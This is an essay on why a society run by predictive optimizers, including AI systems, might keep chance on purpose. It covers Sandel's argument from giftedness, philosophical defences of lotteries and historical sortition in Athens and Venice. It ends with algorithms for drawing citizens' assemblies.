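# Keeping chance on purpose: lotteries and randomization in designed societies

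## The unbidden, lotteries, and why a planned society might want chance

A lottery picks among options with known chances, using a process no participant can predict or influence. Football referees toss a coin to decide who kicks off, courts call jurors by random draw, and some schools with more applicants than places draw names. In each case somebody chose to use chance. Chance determines far more of human life without anyone choosing to use it, such as the weather in a harvest year or the mix of talents a child is born with.

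"The unbidden" is what comes to people without anyone choosing it. Some philosophers and theologians think that certain goods depend on it, among them humility about one's own success, sympathy for people with worse luck, and a readiness to accept what comes. If they are right, a society able to predict and select most outcomes would have to leave some to chance on purpose or find another source of those goods.

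### Sandel's argument from giftedness

The best-known argument for the unbidden concerns parents and genes. The political philosopher Michael Sandel made it in a 2004 magazine essay, *The Case Against Perfection*, and expanded it in a 2007 book of the same name. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that genetic enhancement is safe and available to all, and asks what could still be wrong with it. He rejects loss of autonomy as the answer because a child whose parents leave her genes alone doesn't choose them either. He also rejects unfairness, since some athletes have always had better genes than others. His clearest test case is MicroSort, which sorts sperm so that a couple can choose a child's sex before conception. It destroys no embryos. The clinic offered it only to couples who wanted a child of the sex they had fewer of, which answers the worry about a surplus of boys, so anyone still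 uneasy about it needs another explanation.

Sandel finds the problem in the attitude of the people choosing, which he calls a "drive to mastery". People with this drive overlook giftedness, his name for the fact that our talents, and our children's traits, are not wholly our own doing. A reviewer for the magazine Commonweal noted that a gift in this sense needs no giver, although the word sounds religious. Hauskeller (2011), in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*, reads Sandel's argument as a claim that parents who select a child's traits damage something in themselves, even if the child is perfectly well off.

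The phrase for what they lose, an "openness to the unbidden", comes from the theologian William F. May. He told the US President's Council on Bioethics that parents owe a child two kinds of love (*Council discussion of "The Birth-Mark" by Nathaniel Hawthorne*). Accepting love takes the child as she is, and transforming love seeks her growth. Without the other, acceptance slides into neglect, and constant improvement "badgers and finally rejects". *Learning to love human imperfections*, a report in the local newspaper Portugal Resident, describes a talk in which he used the phrase to argue against cloning children. He said that every person is a "not wholly anticipated" mix of two others, and that parents have to be open to that.

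Sandel accepts some kinds of intervention. He approves of medicine, which he thinks lets a child's natural capacities flourish, and he thinks parents have a duty to cultivate their children's gifts. He also applies his objection consistently, extending it to parents who never alter a child's genes but manage every hour of the child's tennis and exam preparation.

He then argues that if people stopped seeing talents as gifts, they would lose humility, among other things. Parents care deeply about their children but cannot choose what kind they get, and living with this teaches them to put up with the unexpected elsewhere too.

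Chance also keeps our responsibility within bearable limits. People often worry that enhancement would leave us less responsible for what we do, but Sandel expects an "explosion" of responsibility. A basketball coach who can now blame a player for standing in the wrong place could, after enhancement, also blame him for being too short. Parents would be responsible for choosing the wrong traits or for failing to choose the right ones. This implies that even parents who left traits to chance on purpose would lose the limit on their responsibility, because it disappears once they have the option to choose.

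The remaining loss is solidarity, and Sandel uses insurance to explain the mechanism. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 100 people each face a one-in-ten risk of an illness that costs $50,000 to treat. If nobody knows who will fall ill, each can pay about $5,000 into a pool that covers the ten who do. Now suppose a genetic test identifies the ten. The other ninety have no selfish reason to stay, and if they leave, the remaining ten must pay $50,000 each. Sandel thinks something similar holds for success in general. People who regard their talents as luck have more reason to share what those talents earn than people who regard them as an achievement.

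The insurance step is the firmest part of this, since it needs no theory about anyone's character. The step to moral sentiments is weaker, and Sandel himself describes the danger there as "admittedly more speculative". He supports it with examples from sport and parenting, without measurements. There is also a gap that Hauskeller points out: even if humility is a virtue and selection erodes it, that gives only a provisional reason against selecting, which some larger benefit might outweigh. (Critics such as the philosopher John Harris don't grant that humility is a virtue at all.)

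### Machines that predict and select

Sandel was writing about technology that was mostly still in the future. In May, Stein (2026) reported in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that prospective parents can now pick embryos by their predicted risks for thousands of diseases and their odds of having specific traits. One company, Herasight, screens for height, longevity and IQ. Another, Nucleus Genomics, says it can predict body mass index, eye color and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

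The predictions rest on polygenic scores, which add up thousands of tiny genetic influences on a trait. An opinion piece, Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, argues that these scores are typically unreliable for predicting one person's future, let alone an embryo's. The scores also partly reflect environment, because people with similar genes tend to live in the same regions and in similar social circumstances. A couple who choose the embryo with the top score can therefore predict much less about their child than they may think.

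An optimizer is a person, institution or AI system that predicts the results of its options and takes the one it rates best. An embryo clinic that ranks embryos and picks the top one is a small example. "A future optimized by AI" means a society in which AI systems make most of the important choices this way, such as who gets which job or treatment and perhaps who meets whom. An optimizer needs several options, a prediction for each and a way to rate the predicted results. Chance remains wherever one of these is missing, and better AI mostly improves the predictions.

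An optimizer won't introduce chance on its own. Suppose it rates three candidates for a post at 6, 7 and 9. Choosing the best gives 9, while an even lottery among the three gives 22/3, or about 7.3, on average. An average can never exceed the largest number in it, so a system that counts only the rated result will never strictly prefer the lottery, except in contests against an opponent who gains by guessing its next move. To justify losing about 1.7 points on average, someone has to value the draw itself.

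In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) takes the premise to its limit by imagining a "solved world", in which superintelligent AI has arrived safely, people have used it well, and no practical purpose needs human effort any more. Even human nature can be changed. According to a review by Hammerton (2024), Bostrom worries less about the loss of jobs than about a "deep redundancy" that extends even to what people do to improve themselves. Tiny machines could exercise a body while its owner sleeps, and brain editing could replace study. One of his remedies, which he calls "artificial purpose", is for AI to design tasks and challenges that keep people engaged. Keeping chance on purpose resembles that idea, and it invites the same suspicion that difficulties created for people's benefit are not quite real obstacles.

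A solved world is a useful thought experiment even for people who don't believe one is coming. In such a world, people could no longer explain an outcome by saying "we couldn't have known" or "we had no way to choose", so any chance that remained would be there because someone wanted it.

### Four kinds of draw

The historian of science Lorraine Daston points out in *Life, chance & life chances* (2008) that a lottery is orderly, since explicit rules fix who is in it and what they can win. She also notes that it equalizes people's chances without making their lives equal, because people have a use for a lottery only when some results are better than others.

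In the plain form, every option has the same chance. The coin toss before a football match is one of these.

A weighted lottery gives some candidates a larger chance than others, usually because their claims are stronger. A claim is a reason why the good is owed to that particular person. If three people hold one, two and three tickets, their chances are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Several western US states allot scarce hunting permits in roughly this way, giving extra entries to applicants who lost in earlier years.

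A threshold lottery picks at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. A swimming club, for example, might draw its new members from all the children who can swim two lengths. If 40 children qualify for 10 places, each has a one-in-four chance, whether they can swim two lengths or twenty. Sandel has since proposed a draw of this kind for selective colleges.

Sortition means using a lottery to fill public offices or assemblies, and the familiar example is the jury. The term describes the lottery's purpose, so the lottery itself may be plain, weighted or restricted by a threshold.

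### Three things that "chance" runs together

When people say that something happened by chance, they may mean that nobody selected the outcome, that nobody foresaw it, or that nobody arranged the situation that produced it. In ordinary life all three are usually true together, which is why one word covers them, but one can be true without the others.

| Case | Did anyone select the outcome? | Did anyone foresee it? | Did anyone arrange the situation? |
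|---|---|---|---|
| The genes of a child conceived without testing | No | No | No |
| A solar eclipse | No | Yes | No |
| A coin toss before a match | No | No | Yes |
| A sealed draw whose result an outsider has worked out | No | Yes | Yes |
| The embryo with the highest score for height | Yes | Roughly | Yes |

(The child's parents may have planned the pregnancy. They did not set up the shuffling of genes.)

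Beliefs about the world can also change which row a case belongs in. Daston describes how people in ancient Judaism and early medieval Christianity drew lots to learn God's will. They believed that God selected the outcome. The same draw counts as unselected only for people who believe no one controls it.

The goods Sandel describes depend on different features of chance. Parental humility depends on parents being unable to choose their children's traits. The insurance pool fails as soon as people can foresee who will be ill, even if nobody can do anything about it. The burden of responsibility grows once parents have the option to choose, even if they turn it down. A lottery can restore the absence of selection and, with secrecy and a good enough source of randomness, the absence of foresight. It cannot restore a situation that nobody arranged, because someone has to arrange the lottery.

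### The puzzle, and the designer's task

Suppose a couple in a highly optimized society has ten healthy embryos and an accurate forecast for each. They ask the clinic to pick one at random and not to tell them the forecasts. Nobody selected the child they get, but the couple chose to hold the lottery, accepted the list of embryos in it, and could have seen the forecasts if they had asked.

Sandel's text can be read either way on whether chance kept on purpose is good enough. He praises openness to the unbidden because it teaches people "to rein in the impulse to control". People rein in an impulse deliberately, so a couple who could choose and don't might learn this best. But he ends by warning that mastery would leave us with nothing to behold "outside our own will", and a draw that exists because we willed it seems unlikely to solve that problem.

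Anyone designing a society with chance in it must first decide what the chance is for, since a draw meant to keep officials honest may need different rules from one meant to keep winners modest. She must also choose what to leave to chance: public office, scarce goods such as school places, or parts of people's own lives and plans. Then she has to make a draw that no one can foresee or steer, which is harder in a society full of good predictors. She also has to get people to keep to the result when they can see a better-rated option and could easily override the draw (set it aside or repeat it because its result is unwelcome). She should check whether living with lotteries really makes people humbler, readier to accept what they get, or kinder to the unlucky. If it does, she will still have to judge whether chance kept on purpose is unbidden at all.

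## Deciding what the chance is for

A research funder might award grants by lottery for any of several reasons, and each calls for different rules. If it fears that its reviewers favour their friends, it should draw among all eligible applications instead of letting the reviewers rank them. If it trusts the reviewers to find the ten best applications but doubts that anyone can rank those ten, it should let the reviewers choose the ten and draw among them. If it wants winners to stay modest, it should make sure everyone knows that luck decided, though this won't prevent favouritism.

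Most defences of lotteries rely on a fault, such as bias or ignorance, in the judgement that the lottery replaces. These defences weaken as judgement improves, so a society with very good predictors needs to know whether lotteries can be defended on other grounds.

### Shutting out bad reasons

The political theorist Peter Stone developed the best-known defence of this kind in his 2011 book *The Luck of the Draw*. A draw ignores every fact about the candidates, so a selector's prejudices cannot affect it. Stone calls this the sanitizing effect. But a draw also excludes good reasons for choosing someone, such as skill. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes Stone's lottery principle as the view that a lottery is a proper method when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones it excludes.

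An invented example shows how demanding this is. A panel must choose between two applicants, one of whom would do the job better. In 20% of such cases the panel acts on prejudice and always picks the worse applicant. In the other 80% it follows the evidence. If the evidence always points to the better applicant, the panel chooses correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the evidence points to the better applicant only 60% of the time, the panel chooses correctly in 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of cases, and the coin does slightly better. On results alone, then, moderate prejudice justifies a lottery only when the evidence is weak. Anyone who wants a lottery even when the evidence is good has to count prejudice as a wrong in itself, and the principle doesn't specify how much weight to give that wrong.

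Al Hashmi (2022), in *Lotteries and immigration*, reads Stone more strictly, as allowing a lottery only if bad reasons threaten the decision and there are no good reasons for choosing between the candidates. Her example is a mother with one heirloom and several children who want it equally. The mother knows she tends to favour her sons and can't easily stop herself, so she should draw lots.

The two readings lead to different conclusions about real policies. In 2019 more than 200,000 people applied for the H-1B, a US visa for skilled workers, and the government used a lottery to fill 85,000 places. Al Hashmi argues that would-be immigrants almost never have equally strong claims, since one may already have a life in the country and another may have no comparable job available elsewhere. On her strict reading, this rules out the lottery. On the looser reading, a lottery could still be right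 if officials were prejudiced enough. One of Stone's own conditions for a just allocation is that stronger claims come first, which seems to favour the strict reading where claims are at stake.

### The blind break

The political theorist Oliver Dowlen came to lotteries through a 1994 proposal to have randomly selected citizens monitor the secret services for human rights abuses. *The Political Potential of Sortition* (Dowlen, 2008) argues that the defining feature of every lottery is a "blind break", a stage in the middle of the procedure from which the organisers deliberately exclude all rational activity. People reason beforehand about who is eligible and how many places there are, and afterwards about what the winners may do.

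This sounds like Stone's sanitizing effect, and the two men agree on a good deal. In *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone distinguish strong uses of a lottery, where excluding reasons does some good, from weak uses, where it merely does no harm. Rolling a die because it is quick is a weak use, which they compare to using a knife as a paperweight.

Stone and Dowlen differ mostly in emphasis. Stone focuses on the reasons that might sway a decision, and Dowlen focuses more on power. If a draw fills an office, no party leader or patron can hand it out as a favour, so the draw helps to break up concentrations of power. It does this only until the result comes out. After that, anyone can try to bribe the winner, as Stone concedes in passages quoted in a review of *The Luck of the Draw* on the blog Equality by Lot.

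That reviewer doubts that a single negative property can explain everything lotteries are good for. A large assembly chosen by lot resembles the population, which is a positive benefit. Organisers could try to pick a matching assembly by age, sex and occupation, but they could never list every characteristic that might matter. *The Blind Break and the Invisible Hand, Part 1* (2013), a post on the same blog, attributes the resemblance to the law of large numbers, the tendency of big random samples to match the group they come from. Stone counts representation as a strong use of lotteries and Dowlen as a weak one. A designer can leave that dispute open. Even if every benefit of lotteries came from one property, a draw for a representative assembly would still need hundreds of places, while a draw to prevent favouritism might need only one.

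### When reason runs out

The social theorist Jon Elster defended lotteries for a different reason in *Solomonic Judgements* (1989). When nobody can reliably establish grounds for preferring one option, he argued, it is reasonable to use a mechanical procedure. Shkurko, in *Social Randomization*, adds that admitting the limits of reason is more honest than inventing grounds that only look rational. This argument applies even if the decision-maker is perfectly fair, because the problem is her lack of knowledge.

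The legal scholar Neil Duxbury explores a case of this kind in *Random Justice*, which Barbara Goodwin reviewed in Times Higher Education's *Play the lottery, win a million pounds or a legal ruling* (1999). A judge must decide which parent a teenage girl will live with. Her mother has a demanding career and a splendid house near good schools, but sometimes gets on badly with her. Her father lives modestly, has time for her and gets on well with her. The girl has no clear preference. Further inquiry would be slow and painful for the family and might not settle the matter.

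In this case, the judge lacks facts, such as whether the girl would do better at the good school. The judge may also lack a common scale for weighing a good school against a father's time, and more information might not provide one.

Even then, a lottery is permissible but not required. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists four ways to proceed when reasons don't single out an option: picking, randomizing, deferring and judging, by which he means deciding for reasons that one believes in but can't put into words. The judge therefore needs a further reason to toss a coin, perhaps that it would spare the family months in court.

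### Randomization as the default

Shkurko, a sociologist, goes further than Stone, Dowlen or Elster. His Default Randomization Principle makes chance the default in social and political affairs wherever it can be used. The burden of proof would fall on anyone who opposed a lottery.

Shkurko supports this with many practical benefits. Lotteries are cheap, and a grant lottery would free many hours of expert reviewing. They are also simple enough for ordinary citizens to follow. For example, 33 coin tosses give about 8.6 billion combinations, enough to pick one person from the whole world. Lotteries may also soften competition, since losing a coin toss doesn't reflect on the loser. He adds that a draw can be part of a larger procedure, such as one that first tests for minimum competence, and that people should drop the default when they find compelling reasons against it.

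Given that last concession, the principle can mean either that people should consider a lottery before ruling it out, or that they should hold one unless somebody proves it a mistake. The weaker version takes little effort to follow and might turn up some good uses. Under both versions, a hospital should choose its surgeon rather than draw lots, because surgeons differ in skill. For ten grant applications that reviewers can't tell apart, the stronger version implies a draw, which is plausible.

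Random choice is poorly suited to one of Shkurko's own examples. He imagines an official with a few minutes to respond to a nuclear attack and suggests that choosing at random among prepared responses could relieve the paralysing pressure. But the responses would presumably differ enormously in how many people they killed, and the planners who prepared them had time to rank them. The difficulty of choosing in a few minutes doesn't show that the options are equally good.

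The stronger version also needs evidence that lotteries usually do about as well as the methods they replace. Shkurko admits that there is very little. He notes that institutions keep working even though many people hold important positions through inheritance or patronage. That suggests institutions can survive bad selection, but it is a weak argument for adding more. Until there is better evidence, the burden of proof should probably stay with whoever proposes the draw. The default also wouldn't last long in a society with a good optimizer, because the principle accepts a reliable rating as a reason against a draw.

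### Reasons that don't blame the chooser

Some purposes of a lottery, such as respecting equal claims, don't depend on anyone being biased or ignorant. If several people have equally strong claims to a good that they can't share, a plain draw gives each the same chance of it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, following the philosopher Matt Cavanagh, notes that this is more than avoiding favouritism. A mother who gives an heirloom to whichever child telephones first that week needn't be favouring anyone, but a child who rings every day has a much better chance than one at sea. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, thinks that even equal chances are not enough, and that losers should also be able to hear, truthfully, that they could easily have won.

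Another purpose of chance is to keep winners humble. Delannoi and colleagues observe that people who win office by lot can hardly feel specially entitled to it, and that the losers have no reason to defer to them. They think this effect very likely exists but leave open how strong it is. The effect would fail for a winner who believed that God or fate had picked her. A draw for this purpose should be public, and any entry threshold should be low, because someone who got through a fierce contest to enter can be proud of that instead.

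Lotteries can also produce variety. Reviewers tend to reject unconventional research, so a draw may fund projects that a panel never would, and some of those may open up new fields. Shkurko similarly suggests that readers could add randomly chosen sources to those they already follow. A draw for variety needs a wide pool and many repetitions, and it has to let some poor options through.

Unpredictability is useful against opponents. Crowds and looters gathered around aid convoys in Gaza, so Shkurko proposes that agencies could send small loads by drone to random places, where nobody would know to wait. The draw has to stay secret until the last moment, unlike a draw meant to teach humility, which should be as visible as possible.

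The last purpose is the unbidden. Delannoi and colleagues list eight contributions that lotteries might make to politics and regard the list as complete for the current debate. The unbidden isn't on it, and Sandel's argument about parents wasn't about lotteries. A designer who uses a draw for this purpose is therefore adding a purpose of her own. Such a draw should probably include no forecasts of the results, since people who have seen them will know what they passed up.

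### If a perfect optimizer could choose instead

We can separate these purposes by asking whether the reason for a lottery would still hold if a trustworthy, perfectly informed optimizer could choose instead. The optimizer is trustworthy if it has no prejudices or interests of its own and people have good grounds for believing so. It is perfectly informed if it knows what would follow from each option. It may still not know how to weigh one kind of result against another, since that may not be a matter of information. No such optimizer exists, but imagining one shows which reasons depend on the faults of whoever would otherwise choose.

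If the optimizer decides who gets the heirloom, the mother's weakness for her sons no longer matters, so a lottery is no longer needed to prevent bias. Under Stone's principle, there are no bad reasons left to shut out, and the good reasons are as strong as they can be. Doubt about merit is no longer a reason for a lottery either, because the optimizer can identify which of the ten grant applications will lead to a discovery. Conall Boyle, an economist who promotes lotteries, agrees in his blog post *Sanitization, Arrationality or should it be called Super-Humanity?* that if valid rational methods are available "it would be mad to forgo their use", though he thinks such methods are much rarer than people suppose.

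Part of Elster's case holds up better. The optimizer can tell the judge exactly how the girl's life would go with each parent, but if the two lives are good in ways that no scale can compare, the judge still has no basis for choosing. Part of Dowlen's case also holds up. A trustworthy optimizer wouldn't sell offices, which answers the objection to corruption, but it would control all the appointments, and someone could still object to living under that much power, however kindly it was used.

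Variety is a much weaker reason to use chance when every result is already known. Exploring then reveals nothing new, and a system with this knowledge can choose a varied group deliberately, using characteristics that no human organiser would think of. Unpredictability remains a strong reason to use chance for as long as there are opponents.

Equal claims are the hardest case. If the children's claims to the heirloom are exactly equal, the optimizer can't pick the strongest, but it could simply name a child. That is fine if the only point of a lottery is to prevent partiality, because the optimizer isn't partial. The philosopher Tim Henning comes close to this view when he argues, as Shkurko reports, that a lottery has no moral advantage over an arbitrary choice. But if equal chances matter in themselves, naming a child isn't enough, because the daughter who loses may never have had a real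 chance. It isn't enough for Spiekermann either, unless the choice could easily have gone the other way.

Better information also makes ties rarer. If a committee scores ten people's needs from 1 to 5, at least two of them must tie. If an optimizer scores them on a million equally likely levels, the chance of any tie is about 1 in 22,000. A lottery for equal claims would then almost never take place, unless people decided that tiny differences don't count or that weaker claims also deserve some chance.

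A perfect optimizer may even strengthen the case for using lotteries to keep winners humble. Whoever it ranked first would have better grounds for pride than any past winner, because the ranking would be correct. The optimizer could fill every office with people who are already modest, but that wouldn't make anybody more modest. This argument assumes that winning by lot humbles people, which only experiments can settle.

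Preserving the unbidden, meaning what happens without anyone choosing it, is a different kind of purpose. Even a wise choice removes the unbidden, so a better chooser can't make this purpose obsolete. It may still fail, either because the unbidden isn't worth what people give up for it or because it is what Elster called a by-product, something people can't get by aiming at it.

| Purpose | Design it calls for | Does it survive a perfect optimizer? |
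|---|---|---|
| Shutting out bad reasons | Draw at the stage where bias enters | No |
| Doubt about merit | Threshold, then a draw among those nobody can separate | No |
| Options that no scale can compare | Draw only once the facts are in | Yes, if such cases exist |
| Keeping appointments out of anyone's hands | Secure draw, then protection of the winners | Partly |
| Variety and exploration | Wide pool, many draws | Mostly not |
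| Unpredictability | Secret draw, repeated often | Yes, while there are opponents |
| Respect for equal claims | Equal chances for equal claims | Perhaps, but ties become rare |
| Humility in winners | Public draw, low threshold | Yes, if draws do humble people |
| The unbidden | No forecasts, no override | Perhaps |

Real optimizers will fall short of this one, so the purposes marked "no" will remain partial reasons to use a lottery for a long time, and for longest where people can't check whether a system deserves their trust. Shkurko says most citizens can understand a draw but can't judge how a complex decision system works, even with all the information in front of them. But a designer who defends a lottery only as a cure for bias should expect that argument to weaken gradually as the systems improve.

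### The charge of abdication

The main objection to drawing lots is that people who do it are abandoning their duty to judge. Shkurko traces one version to Henning, who thinks that tossing a coin to escape a hard moral choice is itself a moral failure. Duxbury gives the example of a father who loses custody of his daughter on a coin toss and may think the court has treated his case as trivial. In Duxbury's phrase, people want "not right answers but attributable answers", and they cannot hold a coin responsible for a decision.

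Stone replied in a comment under Boyle's post that people can have good reasons for using a procedure that excludes reasons. The mother who draws lots for the heirloom has judged her own bias correctly and acted on that judgement. Stone also told The Irish Times' *Unthinkable* that the failure of imagination may be the critics', because they assume there must be a good reason for preferring one option. Duxbury adds that the alternative to a lottery is often worse than it looks, since a long custody trial exposes the parents' private lives and the court may still give spurious reasons for its decision. He proposes only that some adjudicators work under a deadline, and that a lottery settle any case they haven't decided by then. This version seems the easiest to accept, because adjudicators still try to judge the case first.

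These replies work well for people who are biased or uncertain, because they have good reason to distrust their own judgement. They work less well once a reliable optimizer is available. A mother who could consult it but draws lots anyway can't defend her choice by saying she is unable to judge well, so she has to argue that equal chances, humility, or the unbidden are worth more than the better result she is giving up.

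How convincing that is depends on the stakes. Al Hashmi replaces the heirloom with a pill that all the children need to relieve some discomfort, but without which one daughter will be left paralysed. It is at least plausible that equal chances for all could outweigh one child's somewhat stronger claim to the heirloom, but not the daughter's claim to the pill. Shkurko cites experiments, limited to decisions about whom to save, in which people accepted that a random device was fair but were still reluctant to use it. If the optimizer can identify the child who will be paralysed, the mother should give her the pill, and no purpose in the table is a good enough reason to draw lots.

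## Choosing office-holders by lot

The longest record of rule by lottery comes from ancient Athens, where citizens filled most public offices by lot in the fifth and fourth centuries BC. They combined the draw with checks and filled a few offices by election instead.

### Athens and Venice

The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from Aristotle's school, describes how Athens picked its jurors. Each man who wanted to serve that day handed in a ticket with his name on it. Officials slotted the tickets into rows on a stone slab, the kleroterion, and released black and white cubes one by one from a tube beside it. Everyone in the next row served on a jury if the cube was white and went home if it was black, so a litigant could not know whom to bribe until the draw.

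The Athenians also drew lots for the Council of 500, which prepared the business of the citizens' assembly, and for most of the ten-man boards that ran the city's administration. According to Delannoi and colleagues, one councillor, drawn afresh each day, served as "president" of Athens. A councillor served for one year, and at most twice in his life. Over thirty years the council therefore needed at least 7,500 different men, in a city with perhaps 30,000 adult male citizens. Women, slaves and foreigners were excluded. Parker (2011), in *Randomness and Legitimacy in Selecting Democratic Representatives*, follows the political theorist Bernard Manin in distinguishing the Athenian idea of political equality, an equal opportunity to rule, from the modern idea of an equal right to consent to one's rulers.

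Before a man chosen by lot took office, examiners asked him in public who his parents were, whether he treated them well, and whether he had paid his taxes and done his military service, but they didn't test his skill. When he left office, auditors went through his accounts and any citizen could bring a complaint. Parker cites such checks as evidence that officials can be accountable without facing re-election. The Athenians elected their generals, whose mistakes could lose a war, and let them serve repeated terms.

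Venice combined lots with votes. From 1268 the Great Council, the assembly of Venetian nobles, chose the head of state, or doge, as follows:

| Lots pick | Those people then elect |
|---|---|
| 30 councillors, then 9 of the 30 | 40 men |
| 12 of the 40 | 25 men |
| 9 of the 25 | 45 men |
| 11 of the 45 | 41 men, who elect the doge with at least 25 votes |

The doge was elected, but nobody could tell until the last round whose votes would count. A family that wanted to install its candidate would have had to win over most of the council in advance. Delannoi and colleagues note that the procedure lasted five hundred years. They think drawing lots calms conflict among powerful groups because none needs to fear that another has packed the body that decides.

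Both cities used chance only to pick office-holders from the people in the draw. People decided who could enter the draw, what an office-holder could do and how long he served.

### From the letter to the seat

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually a few dozen to a couple of hundred, chosen by lot to study a public question and recommend what to do. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen residents, of whom typically 2 to 5% volunteer. They also set quotas, for example that a panel of 40 must include between 19 and 21 women. A computer program then draws a panel from the volunteers that meets all the quotas.

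Quotas are necessary because volunteers aren't typical of the public. Graduates, for instance, accept invitations more often than other people do.

Suppose organisers send 30,000 letters and 900 people volunteer for 100 seats. Young people without degrees make up 20% of the public but only 5% of the volunteers, or 45 people. A plain draw would give each volunteer about an 11% chance and would seat about five of these young people. If the organisers reserve 20 seats for them, each of the 45 has about a 44% chance, and each of the other 855 volunteers has about a 9% chance at the remaining 80 seats.

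The 855 have worse odds within the pool, but the two groups' odds are equal if we count from the letters. About 6,000 letters went to young people without degrees, and 20 of them get a seat, which is one in 300. About 24,000 letters went to everyone else, and 80 of them get a seat, also one in 300. The quota cancels out the difference in how readily the two groups volunteer. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), an earlier paper by members of the same research group, accordingly treats fair chances within the pool and fair chances across the population as separate goals.

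The quota can't make the 45 volunteers resemble the 5,955 young people who ignored the letter. For this reason, Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021) questions whether quotas make up for an unrepresentative pool. Politics can skew the pool too. In Swissinfo's *Are citizens’ assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?*, the political scientist Rikki Dean warns that organisers will struggle to recruit a representative sample if right-wing voters see assemblies as a left-wing project and stay away. Organisers could add a quota for past votes, but a quota for interest in politics won't work if uninterested people never reply.

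Compulsory service, as for juries, would solve much of this problem but somewhat restrict people's freedom. It would also bring the office closer to being unbidden, because assembly members would be summoned whether or not they wanted to serve, instead of volunteering.

### Equal chances within the quotas

Real assemblies have several overlapping quotas, so organisers can't just divide seats by volunteers as in the example. Older programs filled the seats one at a time, picking at random among people who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. They usually found a valid panel, but without controlling each volunteer's chance of being on it.

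Flanigan and colleagues tested one such program, LEGACY, on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, mostly people who belonged to several overrepresented groups at once. Volunteering more often could not make up for this. LEGACY typically gave the unluckiest volunteer less than a hundredth of the average chance, and even someone who always said yes would volunteer only 20 to 50 times as often as people who say yes 2 to 5% of the time.

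The team's replacement, LEXIMIN, starts with the chances. It builds up a list of valid panels and gives each a probability, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of serving has as high a chance as the quotas allow. It then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. A single random draw from the list decides the panel. Four of the ten assemblies show the range of results:

| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
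|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

LEGACY did fairly well in the last assembly because the quotas there were loose. The change helped many volunteers. In the median assembly, LEGACY gave 46% of volunteers a lower chance of selection than LEXIMIN gave anyone. Some inequality remains because, as *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes, exactly equal chances are mathematically impossible with a skewed pool.

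For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers converted LEXIMIN's output into 1,000 numbered panels, and the organisers used lottery machines to draw the chosen panel's three-digit number live. Volunteers could look up how many panels they were on, so someone on 47 of them could see that her chance of being selected was 4.7%.

Giving each person an equal chance of selection doesn't determine which people can serve together. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee volunteer for two seats. Tossing a coin to choose either Ann and Ben or Cal and Dee gives everyone a 50% chance, and so does drawing one of the six possible pairs at random. But with the coin toss, Ann can never serve with Cal. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that the selection algorithm LEXIMIN has a similar drawback, because it gives only a few of the possible panels any chance of being chosen.

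Their own program, MaxEntropy, makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. This is equivalent to drawing 100 names from a hat, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw meets them all. Repeating the draw that way would take far too long, but the program uses a shortcut that worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems. People's chances of selection are less equal than under LEXIMIN, though a variant of the program lets organisers set those chances first and then makes the draw as random as possible. De Azevedo and Gölz also argue that an unpredictable panel is harder to bribe.

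LEXIMIN is the better program for a designer who thinks volunteers have equal claims to a seat. If the main aim is to keep people from influencing the result, MaxEntropy is better, because the organisers have nothing left to decide once they have set the quotas.

Neither approach removes the incentive to lie. In the example above, a graduate who pretended to have no degree could raise her chance from 9% to about 43%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) shows that under an algorithm designed to raise the lowest chances, a volunteer who can guess which traits are scarce enough may raise her chance to 100% by claiming them. Some people also drop out after being selected. According to 20 Minutes' *On a débriefé avec des membres de l'Assemblée citoyenne à Paris* (2023), so many members dropped out of Paris's 100-seat assembly that the city let all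 50 alternates sit as full members, to be sure that at least 50 people would attend.

### Should people chosen by lot make the law?

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero thinks office-holders should be chosen by lot. In *Lottocracy* (2024) he argues that elections fail in their main purpose, holding officials to account, because most voters can't follow what officials do about issues such as banking rules or water policy. This leaves the oversight to organised interests, which have the money to influence who gets elected and what those officials do in office.

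Guerrero would replace the elected legislature with many legislatures chosen by lot, each dealing with one subject, such as agriculture or health care. In a version he published in 2014, each legislature would have 300 members serving three-year terms, with 100 new members every year. Members would hear from experts, consult the public, deliberate, and then pass laws. Concentrating on one subject gives ordinary people time to learn it, and the lottery stops lobbyists from grooming candidates.

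The political theorist Hélène Landemore reaches a similar proposal by another route. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she puts a large assembly chosen by lot at the centre of lawmaking, and lets other citizens propose measures and force referendums. She expects the assembly to decide well because its members think in different ways. A room full of able people with similar backgrounds is likely to share the same blind spots. Ariel Procaccia, one of the computer scientists behind LEXIMIN, offers a further reason in *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. He compares an assembly to a legislature whose members have all agreed never to seek another term, which frees them from party pressure. (It also means that they have less to lose by ignoring everyone else.)

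Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati object to proposals like these in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024). If an assembly's decisions are binding, everyone outside it must obey people they didn't choose and can't vote out. Defenders say the members are just like the rest of us, but the members spend months studying the question in a process meant to let them change their minds. By the time they decide, their opinions may no longer match the public's, so their initial resemblance to the public gives outsiders little reason to defer to them.

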